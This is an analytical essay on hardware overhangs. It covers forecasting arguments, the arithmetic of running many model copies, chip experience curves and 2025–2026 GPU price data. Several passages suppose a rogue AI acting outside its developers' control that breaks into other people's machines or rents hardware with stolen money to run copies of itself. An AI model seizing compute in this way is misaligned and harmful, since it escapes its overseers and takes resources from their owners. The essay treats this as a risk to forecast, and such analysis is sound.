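# Hardware overhangs: cheaper chips, compressed models and the computing power a rogue AI could use

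## What a hardware overhang is and which kinds there are

A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing hardware than a newly possible AI system needs, so that many copies of the system, or much larger versions of it, can run soon after the first one works. Some writers call it a "computing overhang" or "compute overhang". The idea comes from AI forecasting, where it matters mostly because of timing. With a large overhang, one capable system could become a great many within days, because nobody would have to build more chips first.

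Suppose a program does the work of one skilled researcher and needs one machine. Copying it takes minutes, so whoever controls a thousand such machines can have the equivalent of a thousand researchers the same day. If the program splits well over several processors, they might instead run a hundred copies, each ten times as fast. But if the program needs all thousand machines to run at all, there is no overhang, because a second copy would require another thousand machines.

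### Why hardware might pile up

The argument behind the term goes back to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a paper presented at a conference in Munich. The paper starts from a forecast that several AI researchers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, had made in different versions. Hardware would keep improving exponentially, making processing power beyond that of a human brain cheap within several decades. Somebody would then write the software for human-level AI within about two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The "singularity" in the title, also called an intelligence explosion, is the runaway growth that might follow as AI systems design better AI systems.

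Critics usually attack the middle step, since fast chips do not tell anyone how to write an intelligent program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if the critics are right. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary he published the day after the talk, gives the reasoning in a form that one can lay out in four steps:

1. What an AI can accomplish grows with the hardware it gets, because its owners can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
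2. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest machine they can afford is big enough. The AI fills that machine, which Sandberg pictured as a future counterpart of Google's servers or of the Sequoia supercomputer, and little computing power remains for further copies. An intelligence explosion can then go no faster than the growth of hardware.
3. If software is the bottleneck, chips pass the level that a human-level AI needs and go on improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, one AI takes up a small part of the available hardware, and the rest can run copies at once.
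4. So anyone who thinks the software is easy should expect human-level AI early, with a gradual rise afterwards. Anyone who thinks it is hard should expect it late, with a sudden one.

The surplus grows with the length of the delay. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, then a software delay of 15 years allows ten doublings. The same money then buys 1,024 times as much hardware at the end as at the start, which gives the thousand machines in the example above.

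Sandberg cited history as evidence for a software bottleneck. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen nearly as much. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, though better software often brought larger jumps. He attributed the slow progress to serial bottlenecks in research: insights are rare, each experiment has to wait for the previous one's results, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

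That explanation is hard to reconcile with step 1. If serial limits slow a large group of human researchers, they also slow a large group of AI copies, so a thousand copies would do much less than a thousand times the research of one. Running fewer, faster copies on the same hardware avoids part of the problem, but it doesn't speed up physical experiments. The size of an overhang therefore determines how many copies can run, but is only a loose guide to how much faster research would go.

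Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough that came late, after long disappointment, and took effect almost at once. He also worried that it would reward whoever moved first and skimped on safety. He raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to.

### Bostrom's definition and an early objection

Other writers soon repeated the inference. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, stressed that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available by the time the software is written may run an AI far faster than a human thinks. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, stressed that AIs copied across the available hardware could quickly outnumber people.

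The term "hardware overhang" reached a wide readership through *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He uses it in his account of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He expresses the speed of the takeoff as the effort and skill going into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. He thought hardware would be among the easier things to improve. In the short term, he argues on page 72, twice the funding buys twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of the system. A system that first runs on a PC could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, whereas one that first runs on a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. On page 73, he defines a hardware overhang as the possibility that, when somebody creates human-level software, enough computing power will already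 be available to run "vast numbers of copies at great speed".

Bostrom was less sure than later retellings suggest that a human-level AI could be copied cheaply. He argues that as digital minds take up a growing share of the world's computers, investors would bid up the price of hardware until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy earned. On page 77 of *Superintelligence* he adds that the first human-level machine may come out of a large project on expensive supercomputers, after Moore's law has run out. More copies would then be expensive, and waiting would not make them cheaper. In a later chapter he concludes that faster hardware progress is, on balance, not a good thing. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, his reasons are that a bigger overhang leaves less time to respond, makes it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can reach, and gives small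 and possibly careless projects a better chance.

*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Almost all of the world's hardware is already in use, serving web pages, rendering films, keeping bank accounts and running older AI models. An overhang consists of whatever hardware its owners, or somebody else, could switch to powerful AI. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, there is no overhang, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

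Critics replied that no sensible developer would let such a surplus build up. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that anyone with a promising AI design would already be running it near the limit of the hardware they could get, so Bostrom's scenario requires researchers to pass up available gains for years. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post from the same reading group, had made a milder claim that if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, it would be surprising for a project to reach human level without having used a lot of it. Another commenter suggested that extra hardware might be useless to an AI below some threshold of ability, or that a human-level AI might be able to earn or steal the money for more, but found neither answer satisfying. The threshold would itself need explaining, and the extra money would matter more to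 "9 men in a basement" than to a government project.

The objection works well against a program that needs about as much hardware to develop as to run, but much less well against present AI systems, which take vastly more computation to develop than to run. Even a developer who used every available resource to build such a system has most of the hardware free once it is finished. The essay's other objection, that many algorithms do not run faster on more processors, applies to speeding up a single AI but not to running separate copies, which need no parallel algorithm.

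### One term, several meanings

By 2023 people were using the word for rather different things, and Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that there was no consensus definition. When he asked some friends, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement means nothing until one says how good the methods are. He advised avoiding the term or defining it at every use. If there had to be one definition, he preferred to say that there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Training is the one-time computation that produces a model. A laboratory decides how large a training run is, and an outsider can estimate its size.

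Replies to the post raised two main objections. One commenter pointed out that the proposal has little to do with Bostrom's subject, takeoff, which is what happens after somebody builds artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). The size of today's training runs is relevant to how soon AGI is built. The commenter suggested distinguishing two kinds of overhang. A "pre-AGI" overhang exists if researchers could find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before they have scaled training to the largest attainable size. A "post-AGI" overhang is the gap between what the first AGI achieves with a given amount of computing power and what a more efficient design, found with that AGI's help, would achieve with the same amount.

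The other difficulty was that somebody might be one easy insight away from building AGI on a budget far below that of the largest runs to date. The same commenter thought this possibility deserved a name even though nobody can measure it. Stein-Perlman agreed that such concepts were useful in some contexts. Another reply listed seven things its writer had used the word for, including breakthroughs by people far from the largest laboratories, the quick reduction of a new system's computing needs once it works, and the difference between the computing it takes to build an AI and the computing it takes to run one.

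The LessWrong reference page *Computing Overhang* uses the term only for cases in which new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example, from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is a benchmark production planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. A similar idea appears in the recent debate over a "software intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that capabilities jump on existing hardware.

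These definitions are mostly compatible. Stein-Perlman's concerns the hardware for training a model, Bostrom's concerns the hardware for running one, and the algorithmic versions concern how much hardware either task needs. The broad sense, more hardware than a newly possible system needs, covers all of them, as long as one specifies whether the hardware is for training or running a model and who could get it.

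### Branwen's four kinds

The essayist Gwern Branwen had clarified several of these points two years earlier, in a few sentences on a forum thread titled *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near*. The thread most likely dates from July 2021, because another contribution, a fictional look back from ten years later, is dated 12 July 2031. Somebody had asked whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, had used up the hardware overhang. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model, also called weights), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2.

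Branwen answered that GPT-3 had used up one of several overhangs. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 because OpenAI had spent about as much as a small industrial research budget allows, and earlier projects had spent much less. Going well beyond GPT-3 would take vastly larger budgets, though he reckoned these at only a tenth of the cost of a failed drug candidate, or a thousandth of the cost of a failed European fusion reactor or particle collider. He thought nobody had spent that much because nobody in charge at the relevant companies truly believed that simply making models larger would keep working.

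Branwen listed three other overhangs besides this budget overhang. One comes from the experience curve, the tendency of unit costs to fall as cumulative production grows. According to Branwen, the cost of computing halves every year or two. Another comes from distilling, compressing or sparsifying a model, which means making a smaller or sparser version that does nearly the same work. The last is the world's existing computing infrastructure, if a rogue agent (an AI acting against its developers' intentions and outside their control) can use it. Branwen wrote that the budget overhang was the binding one "for now", that the others would become relevant later, under different circumstances, and that many of them were still growing.

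The list fits the older definitions better than its casual form suggests. The budget overhang is nearly what Stein-Perlman later proposed as the meaning of the term. Shulman and Sandberg's argument relies on falling costs. Compression is the quick reduction in computing needs that one of Stein-Perlman's commenters had in mind, and Bostrom mentions in passing that a project might commandeer other people's computers. Branwen's "for now" is out of date, because training budgets have grown by orders of magnitude since 2021. The list also omits the machines that trained the model, which can run copies without any price fall, compression or theft. The size of that surplus depends on how much computing power it takes to train the model and to run it.

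### What training and running a model take

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word on average. To process one token, a model multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Running a model, or inference, therefore costs about

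inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters.

In training, the model makes this same forward pass over each token of its training text. A second pass then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and it costs about twice as much as the forward one. That adds four operations per weight, six in all:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Both are approximations that leave out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count towards the FLOP, but all the parameters still have to be in memory.

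The training formula shows why parameter counts alone are a poor guide to what anyone can build. A participant in the 2021 thread considered a model with a quadrillion parameters, roughly 10,000 times GPT-3's number, and assumed that its developers would also train it about 100 times as long. Training it would then take a million times the computing work. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train, so at the same prices this model would cost trillions, more than any budget overhang could cover. Branwen advised participants to stop discussing parameters and count only computing, because people can set up models far larger than they can afford to train.

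Memory is a separate requirement, and for running copies it is often the tighter one. The weights occupy

bytes for weights = parameters × bits per weight / 8.

Each instance also needs a key-value cache, its working memory for the text at hand. For every token of that text, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, so

bytes for cache = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens of text.

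Many instances on one machine can share a single set of weights, but each generally needs its own cache because it is working on its own text.

A hypothetical but ordinary model might have 100 billion parameters, all active, and be trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating each token would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At 16 bits per weight, the weights fill 200 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip used as a yardstick for the speed of others, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need three H100s. If the model has 80 layers and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, every token of text adds about 0.33 megabytes of cache. An instance with 10,000 tokens of context needs about 3.3 gigabytes of cache, and one with 100,000 tokens needs about 33.

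A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up 200, and the remaining 440 are enough for about 134 instances with 10,000 tokens of context each, or 13 with 100,000. An AI agent that keeps a long record of its work in context therefore needs about ten times as much hardware as one that keeps a short record, even when both run the same model.

Dividing the training formula by the inference formula gives the surplus from training, which is 3 × training tokens. The computation used to train a model could therefore generate three times as much text as the model learned from, or 30 trillion tokens in the example. If training took 100 days, the same machines could run about 350,000 instances for the next 100 days, each writing ten tokens a second.

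This figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that the chips do arithmetic as efficiently when generating text as in training, and it ignores memory. Accounting for memory lowers it considerably. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, the training run would have occupied about 1,700 H100s, or some 217 servers with eight chips each. At 134 instances per server, those servers can hold about 29,000 instances.

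In this example, a developer that used all its hardware for training could still run tens of thousands of copies of the AI straight afterwards. That answers much of the objection that developers would already be using all their hardware, since it would be free once training ended. It also weakens the second step of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, where the first AI fills its builders' machine. But the conclusion depends on how the AI works. If it reaches human level only by writing enormous amounts of intermediate reasoning, or by making hundreds of attempts at each task, each piece of finished work takes many more tokens, and 29,000 instances may amount to only a few hundred useful workers.

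### Counting instances

All of this fits into one formula:

number of instances = hardware within reach / hardware per instance.

Both quantities have to be in the same unit, such as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. An instance also needs memory, so hardware per instance is the share of a chip's speed or the share of its memory that the instance needs, whichever is larger. In the example, the memory share is larger. An instance with 10,000 tokens of text takes about 0.06 of an H100, and one with 100,000 tokens takes about 0.6. The hardware "within reach" depends on who would use it. A company is limited by its budget, a government by its powers, and an AI by the machines it could break into or rent with stolen money.

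| Overhang | Where the spare hardware comes from | Term of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Developers spend far less than they could | Hardware within reach, first of all for training |
| Experience curve | Each dollar buys more computing as time passes | Hardware within reach at a fixed budget |
| Compression | A smaller version does nearly the same work | Hardware per instance |
| World's existing computers | Machines that other people own | Hardware within reach of an agent that need not buy them |

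The budget overhang differs from the others because spending more can either raise or lower the number of copies. Buying more machines raises it, but training a larger model can lower it, since a model with ten times the active parameters needs about ten times the FLOP for each token and ten times the memory for its weights. The larger model is more capable, but the formula does not include capability.

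The two terms also depend on each other. Storing the example model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks them from 200 gigabytes to 50. The eight-chip server can then run about 180 short-text instances instead of 134. The gain is only a third because the caches take up most of the memory. A single H100 cannot hold the 16-bit weights, but it can run nine instances with the 4-bit weights. Shrinking a model therefore lets each server run more instances and also adds whole classes of computers that could not run the model on their own before.

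## How the experience curve makes computing cheaper

The second of Branwen's overhangs comes from the experience curve, which engineers first noticed in aircraft factories. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Workers got faster with practice, and managers found better tools and a better order for the work. Economists have since found similar curves for many other products and call the general rule Wright's law.

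### Wright's law and Moore's law

Let x be the number of units produced so far and c(1) the cost of the first one. Under Wright's law, the newest unit costs

c(x) = c(1) × x^(−b).

The exponent b differs from product to product. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large x already is. For Wright's airplanes 2^(−b) was about 0.8, which makes b about 0.32, so the thousandth airplane needed about 11 percent of the labor of the first. Reaching a thousand airplanes took about ten doublings, and ten more would bring the total to about a million, so cost keeps falling at a steady pace only if production keeps growing.

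Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Forecasters now use his name for a more general rule in which cost depends on the date alone:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−mt).

Here t is time and m is the rate of decline. The rate is the same whether factories make a thousand chips that year or a billion.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two rules can produce the same curve. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, then x(t) = x(0) × e^(gt), and putting this into Wright's formula gives

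c(t) = c(0) × e^(−bgt),

which is Moore's law with m = bg. Someone who has only cost and output figures from a period of steady growth can't tell which rule is at work.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two rules using past cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from chemicals to transistors. For one past year after another, they fitted Wright's law, Moore's law and several other formulas, including one based on annual rather than cumulative output, to the data up to that year and checked the forecasts against what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The narrow margin fits Sahal's argument, because production of these technologies had tended to grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, tested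 forecasts for 51 products and technologies and also found that the experience curve often gives much the same forecasts as a plain exponential decline.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. Suppose the cumulative output of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, and manufacturers then hold annual output flat. The next doubling takes 17 months, the one after it nearly three years, and the third nearly six. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling, so it now falls more and more slowly, whereas under Moore's law it falls as fast as before. A forecast based on Wright's law that chips will be far cheaper in ten years therefore depends on buyers purchasing enormous numbers of them in the meantime.

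### Learning inside chip factories

A chip factory prints many copies of a chip onto one silicon wafer, and early in a production run many of them are defective. As engineers fix the causes, more chips on each wafer work, and the cost per working chip falls. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this with quarterly data on the makers of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate averaged 20 percent, the same as for Wright's airplanes. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did when a competitor made one. Experience from earlier generations carried over to only two of the seven.

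More recently, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used an economic model of the industry to estimate learning by doing in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. Their preliminary estimates suggest that it exists but is weaker than commonly believed. They also found that much of the learning crosses borders, probably in part because companies that design chips but own no factories share their knowledge with the manufacturers they hire.

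If most of what a factory learns applies only to the current generation of chips, practice can't account for most of the long fall in the cost of computing. The rest has to come from new designs and manufacturing processes. Chip companies fund those largely from sales, so higher production still lowers costs by increasing research budgets, but the effect may take years.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

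For some years the usual estimate was that price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, improved by about 30 percent a year. It came from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. At that rate, the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every 2.6 years, which is slower than Branwen's "every year or two". Another Epoch AI analysis had found that the price-performance of GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI runs, doubled every 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPU on sale at any time.

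The institute's newest estimate is faster. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI took the combined performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 chip models, and divided it by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 of these bit-operations per second at the start and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end. The fitted trend is 49 percent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent a year. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, so the result depends somewhat on how one fits a trend to the twelve uneven quarterly figures. With either figure, Branwen's range now looks about right, at least at its slow end.

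Most of the gain came in one jump. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. Epoch AI estimates that the price of the H100 itself fell only 13 percent, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Over the same two years, cumulative spending on the H100 and the similar H200 more than quadrupled. Wright's original curve, at 20 percent per doubling, would have cut the price by over a third. Nvidia's production cost may have fallen that much, but if so, the company kept most of the saving.

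All of these figures are prices, whereas Wright's law is about costs. Google's TPU v6e has the highest price-performance in the data, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about two and a half times the average at the end of 2025. Google designs that chip for its own use, so Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a profit as large as Nvidia's. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin, price-performance could jump without anyone learning to make chips more cheaply. Regulation can lower it. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules, gave buyers only about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100.

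The chips that provide the cheapest computing have also become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. It offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, but a buyer who can afford only one P100 can't benefit from that improvement.

### A rough learning rate for AI computing

One can combine price-performance with output to estimate a learning rate. Suppose the cumulative output of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the tripling of the world's stock that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates for 2025. With price-performance growing 1.3-fold a year,

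doublings of output per year = log2(3.3) ≈ 1.72

cost after one doubling = 1.3^(−1/1.72) ≈ 0.86.

Each doubling of output then lowers cost by about 14 percent. With the newer figure of 49 percent a year, the reduction is about 21 percent, and Epoch's confidence interval gives a range of 16 to 25 percent.

The match between 21 percent and the classic 20 percent is probably a coincidence, because the calculation is partly circular. It measures output in computing power, so a new chip that is twice as powerful at the same price raises output and lowers cost per unit even if nobody learned anything from practice. In the 3.3-fold example, better price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.3 and higher spending for a factor of 2.5. The 14 percent becomes 18 percent when measured against cumulative spending instead.

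AI chip manufacturers also gain relevant experience from phone and computer chips, which they make with much the same processes and had been making for decades before AI chips sold in large numbers. Total chip output doubles far less often than AI chip output, so measuring against total output would give a much larger fall in the cost of computing per doubling.

Correcting for other omissions would lower the estimate. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that statistical estimates tend to credit learning with too much of a cost decline when some of the decline would have happened anyway. If half of the yearly improvement in AI chips would have happened no matter how many chips were made, the 14 percent falls to about 7. The calculation also describes a few years of very fast growth, and there is little reason to think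 the same percentage would hold if spending slowed.

### How cheaper chips become an overhang

In Shulman and Sandberg's argument, chips get cheaper while researchers look for a missing idea. The longer this delay and the faster price-performance grows, the more instances a fixed budget buys once they find it. The table shows how many times more instances it buys for three lengths of delay.

| Growth of price-performance | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
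|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent a year (Rahman) | 1.7 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Doubling every two years (slow end of Branwen's range) | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 49 percent a year (Epoch AI) | 2.2 | 7.3 | 54 |
| Doubling every year (fast end of Branwen's range) | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

A little over a million dollars buys 40 H100s at $26,000 each, enough for five servers. These chips could run about 670 instances of the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section, each with 10,000 tokens of context. After a five-year delay, the same money would buy enough computing power for about 2,500 instances at 30 percent annual growth, or 4,900 at 49 percent. After ten years, it would buy enough for about 9,200 or 36,000. The choice of growth rate hardly matters for short delays, but it changes the number of instances by a factor of four over a decade.

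These averages don't show how much the gain from waiting depends on the exact dates. On Epoch's quarterly figures, the same money bought only about 6 percent more computing in the middle of 2024 than in early 2023. By the end of 2025, it bought about 2.4 times as much as in the middle of 2024, although the second period was only three months longer than the first.

The table also assumes that memory gets cheaper as fast as arithmetic. Epoch's figures cover only peak arithmetic, but in the example memory limits the number of instances more than arithmetic does. A chip with twice the speed and the same memory would hold no more instances, though each could run faster.

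The chips also have to exist already. A lower price lets a developer order more of them, but an order takes months to fill, which is too slow for the sudden multiplication that makes overhangs worrying. A large stock that other people have bought for other purposes and could sell or rent out would make it sudden. Under Wright's law, those purchases also bring the price down. In Shulman and Sandberg's time, the buyers were mostly gamers, businesses and web companies. Today a large share of buyers want the chips for existing AI, which weakens the mechanism in one respect. If a new system can replace the AI models now running on those chips, it can get the chips quickly, but only by outbidding the people who use those models.

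Developers also rarely leave cheap hardware idle, as Bostrom's critics pointed out. They use it to train larger models and to run more computation per task. If the hardware used by each instance grows as fast as price-performance improves, the same budget runs the same number of instances every year, and the experience curve produces more capable AI instead of more copies. Falling costs therefore create a surplus only when AI progress is held back by an obstacle that more computing can't overcome.

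### The price rise of 2026

Renting chips became more expensive in 2026. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. On-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long commitment, had sold out for every type of GPU. In May Epoch AI put the year's increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30 percent, and thought the most likely cause was OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue was growing very fast.

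By the middle of October, actual rentals of an H100 averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The $1.70 and $2.74 figures don't form a single series, because the indexes cover different kinds of contract, but the upward direction is clear enough. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported at the end of November that GPU rents had risen over the year even though prices per token had fallen.

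At $1.70 an hour, a million dollars rents 67 H100s for a year, enough to run about 1,100 instances of the example model. At $2.35 an hour, it rents 49, enough for about 800 instances.

Memory prices also rose sharply, according to SemiAnalysis, both for DRAM, the working memory of computers, and for NAND, the flash memory that stores files. A memory shortage matters in the example because the weights and the key-value caches both take up memory.

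GPU rents can rise even as each new generation of chips costs less per FLOP, because demand can grow faster than supply. A new data center or chip factory takes a long time to build, so over a few months the number of GPUs for rent is nearly fixed, and the rent depends on what the highest bidders will pay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarized an estimate that the number of tokens the world's hardware can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold, though the two are hard to compare directly. Production cost limits rents only in the longer run, as high rents lead companies to build more.

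The gap between rent and cost can be very wide. If an H100 costs $26,000 and runs without pause for five years, the chip costs about 59 cents an hour. Electricity, networking and the building add to that, but much of a $2.35 hourly rent can still be profit. *Adding It Up*, an October newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), made a similar comparison for whole data centers. Construction costs, spread over five years, came to between $8.6 million and $11.4 million per megawatt per year. Contracts lasting three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt per year, so an owner who could keep signing them would earn back the construction cost in 13 to 17 months, before running costs.

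### A temporary shortage or the end of cheap computing

According to Cape Fear Advisors, five-year contracts paid only $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt per year, less than half the short-term price. This is some evidence that the shortage is temporary, because an owner who expected it to last would have little reason to accept such a low price for five years. But owners may also accept a low price to get a loan, since lenders prefer long contracts, and the cheapest of these contracts, between Microsoft and the data-center company IREN, dates from November 2025, before most of the price rise.

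Rents then began to fall in the last weeks of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning servers that sellers couldn't place. In the spring, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power at the data centers of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that by 30 November Anthropic was handing chips back and SpaceX had cut the rent it charged for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh added that new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia might free more of them for American developers. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some startups had committed to more servers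 than they could use.

The argument that computing will stay scarce starts with how much companies are spending on it. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. It notes that such spending already consumes most of their operating profits, and that the leading developers could be using most of the world's AI computing within a few years. After that, they could keep growing at their present rate only if total spending more than doubled every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Phillips expects costs to rise because of more expensive loans and political resistance to new data centers. And if Bostrom is right that investors will bid up the price of hardware, it will cost more to rent as AI becomes more useful, regardless of what it costs to make.

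Demand may not keep growing that fast, though. Phillips also reported that customers were using far more AI while their spending on it had slowed sharply, because tokens had become so cheap. The slowdown was greatest among the companies that used AI most. The evidence from November and December therefore favors a temporary shortage of GPUs, but it covers only a few weeks and comes largely from brokers and commentators, and little of it concerns memory.

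The size of an overhang differs less between the two outcomes than one might expect. Scarcity makes extra copies expensive for anyone who has to rent hardware, but the hardware still exists. Companies that own their chips can switch them to a new system whatever the rental price, and so could an agent that got access without paying. A glut is more dangerous in the short run, because someone who finds a much better algorithm while servers are unsold can rent thousands at once, cheaply and without displacing other users. If the glut then leads companies to order fewer chips, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly in the following years.

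## How far training could be scaled up at once, and what a pause does

The budget overhang in Branwen's list concerns the size of a developer's budget, whereas falling chip prices let the same budget buy more computing power. Soon after GPT-3 came out, Andy Jones tried to work out in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) how much larger a model developers could train by spending more. He predicted that GPT-3 would within months trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

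### Jones's forecast

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Spending a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger would have taken around 1 percent of the three companies' combined spending. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

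He also thought the computing could cost less than OpenAI had paid. He measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. That much computing cost about $1,000 on Nvidia's V100, a data-center chip priced at $10,000, and would cost about $25 on a $1,000 gaming card used in a mode designed for neural networks. Jones treated $25 as a lower bound that nobody would reach in practice, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

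He then went through what might stop such a project if money didn't:

- OpenAI's own analysis suggested that the gains from scaling would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. At $1,000 each, that is $10 million of computing, only twice what GPT-3 took.
- A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text. Jones thought developers could find that much, since the world's books alone hold more than 10 trillion words.
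- Connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500. Designing and testing methods for it might take longer than a few months.
- GPT-3 used about 500 GPU-years, and 500 V100s were about 1 percent of what Nvidia's data-center business sold in a quarter.

Jones gave the last point too little weight. If GPT-3 took a year to train on 1 percent of a quarter's chip sales, a project 100 times larger would have needed the whole quarter's output, and several companies trying at once would have had to wait for factories to expand. So in 2020 the surplus of money was much larger than the surplus of suitable chips.

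Nine months later, nobody had announced a training run anywhere near 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Jones called his own post "shrill" and said that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, but considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He thought he had wrongly assumed that other people had reacted to GPT-3 roughly as he had, when he was the only person he knew of who had dropped everything to work on AI safety. He hadn't changed his mind about the money, but he now thought the people who controlled it would be harder to persuade.

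Branwen had offered much the same explanation in the discussion under Jones's post, when someone asked why Google, which had invented the type of network GPT-3 uses, hadn't already trained something larger in private. He answered that Google's main AI group was too practical to spend heavily on anything it didn't expect to put into a product. DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as a guide, and so saw no reason to focus on size. OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could not have beaten DeepMind with the same approach, so it bet on scaling. Rivals could have afforded to copy it but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Branwen was guessing at motives from outside, but his explanation fits what followed. Within two years, according to a later reply in the same discussion, both Google groups had moved enormously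 towards scaling.

The gap therefore took years to close. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

### How much headroom is left

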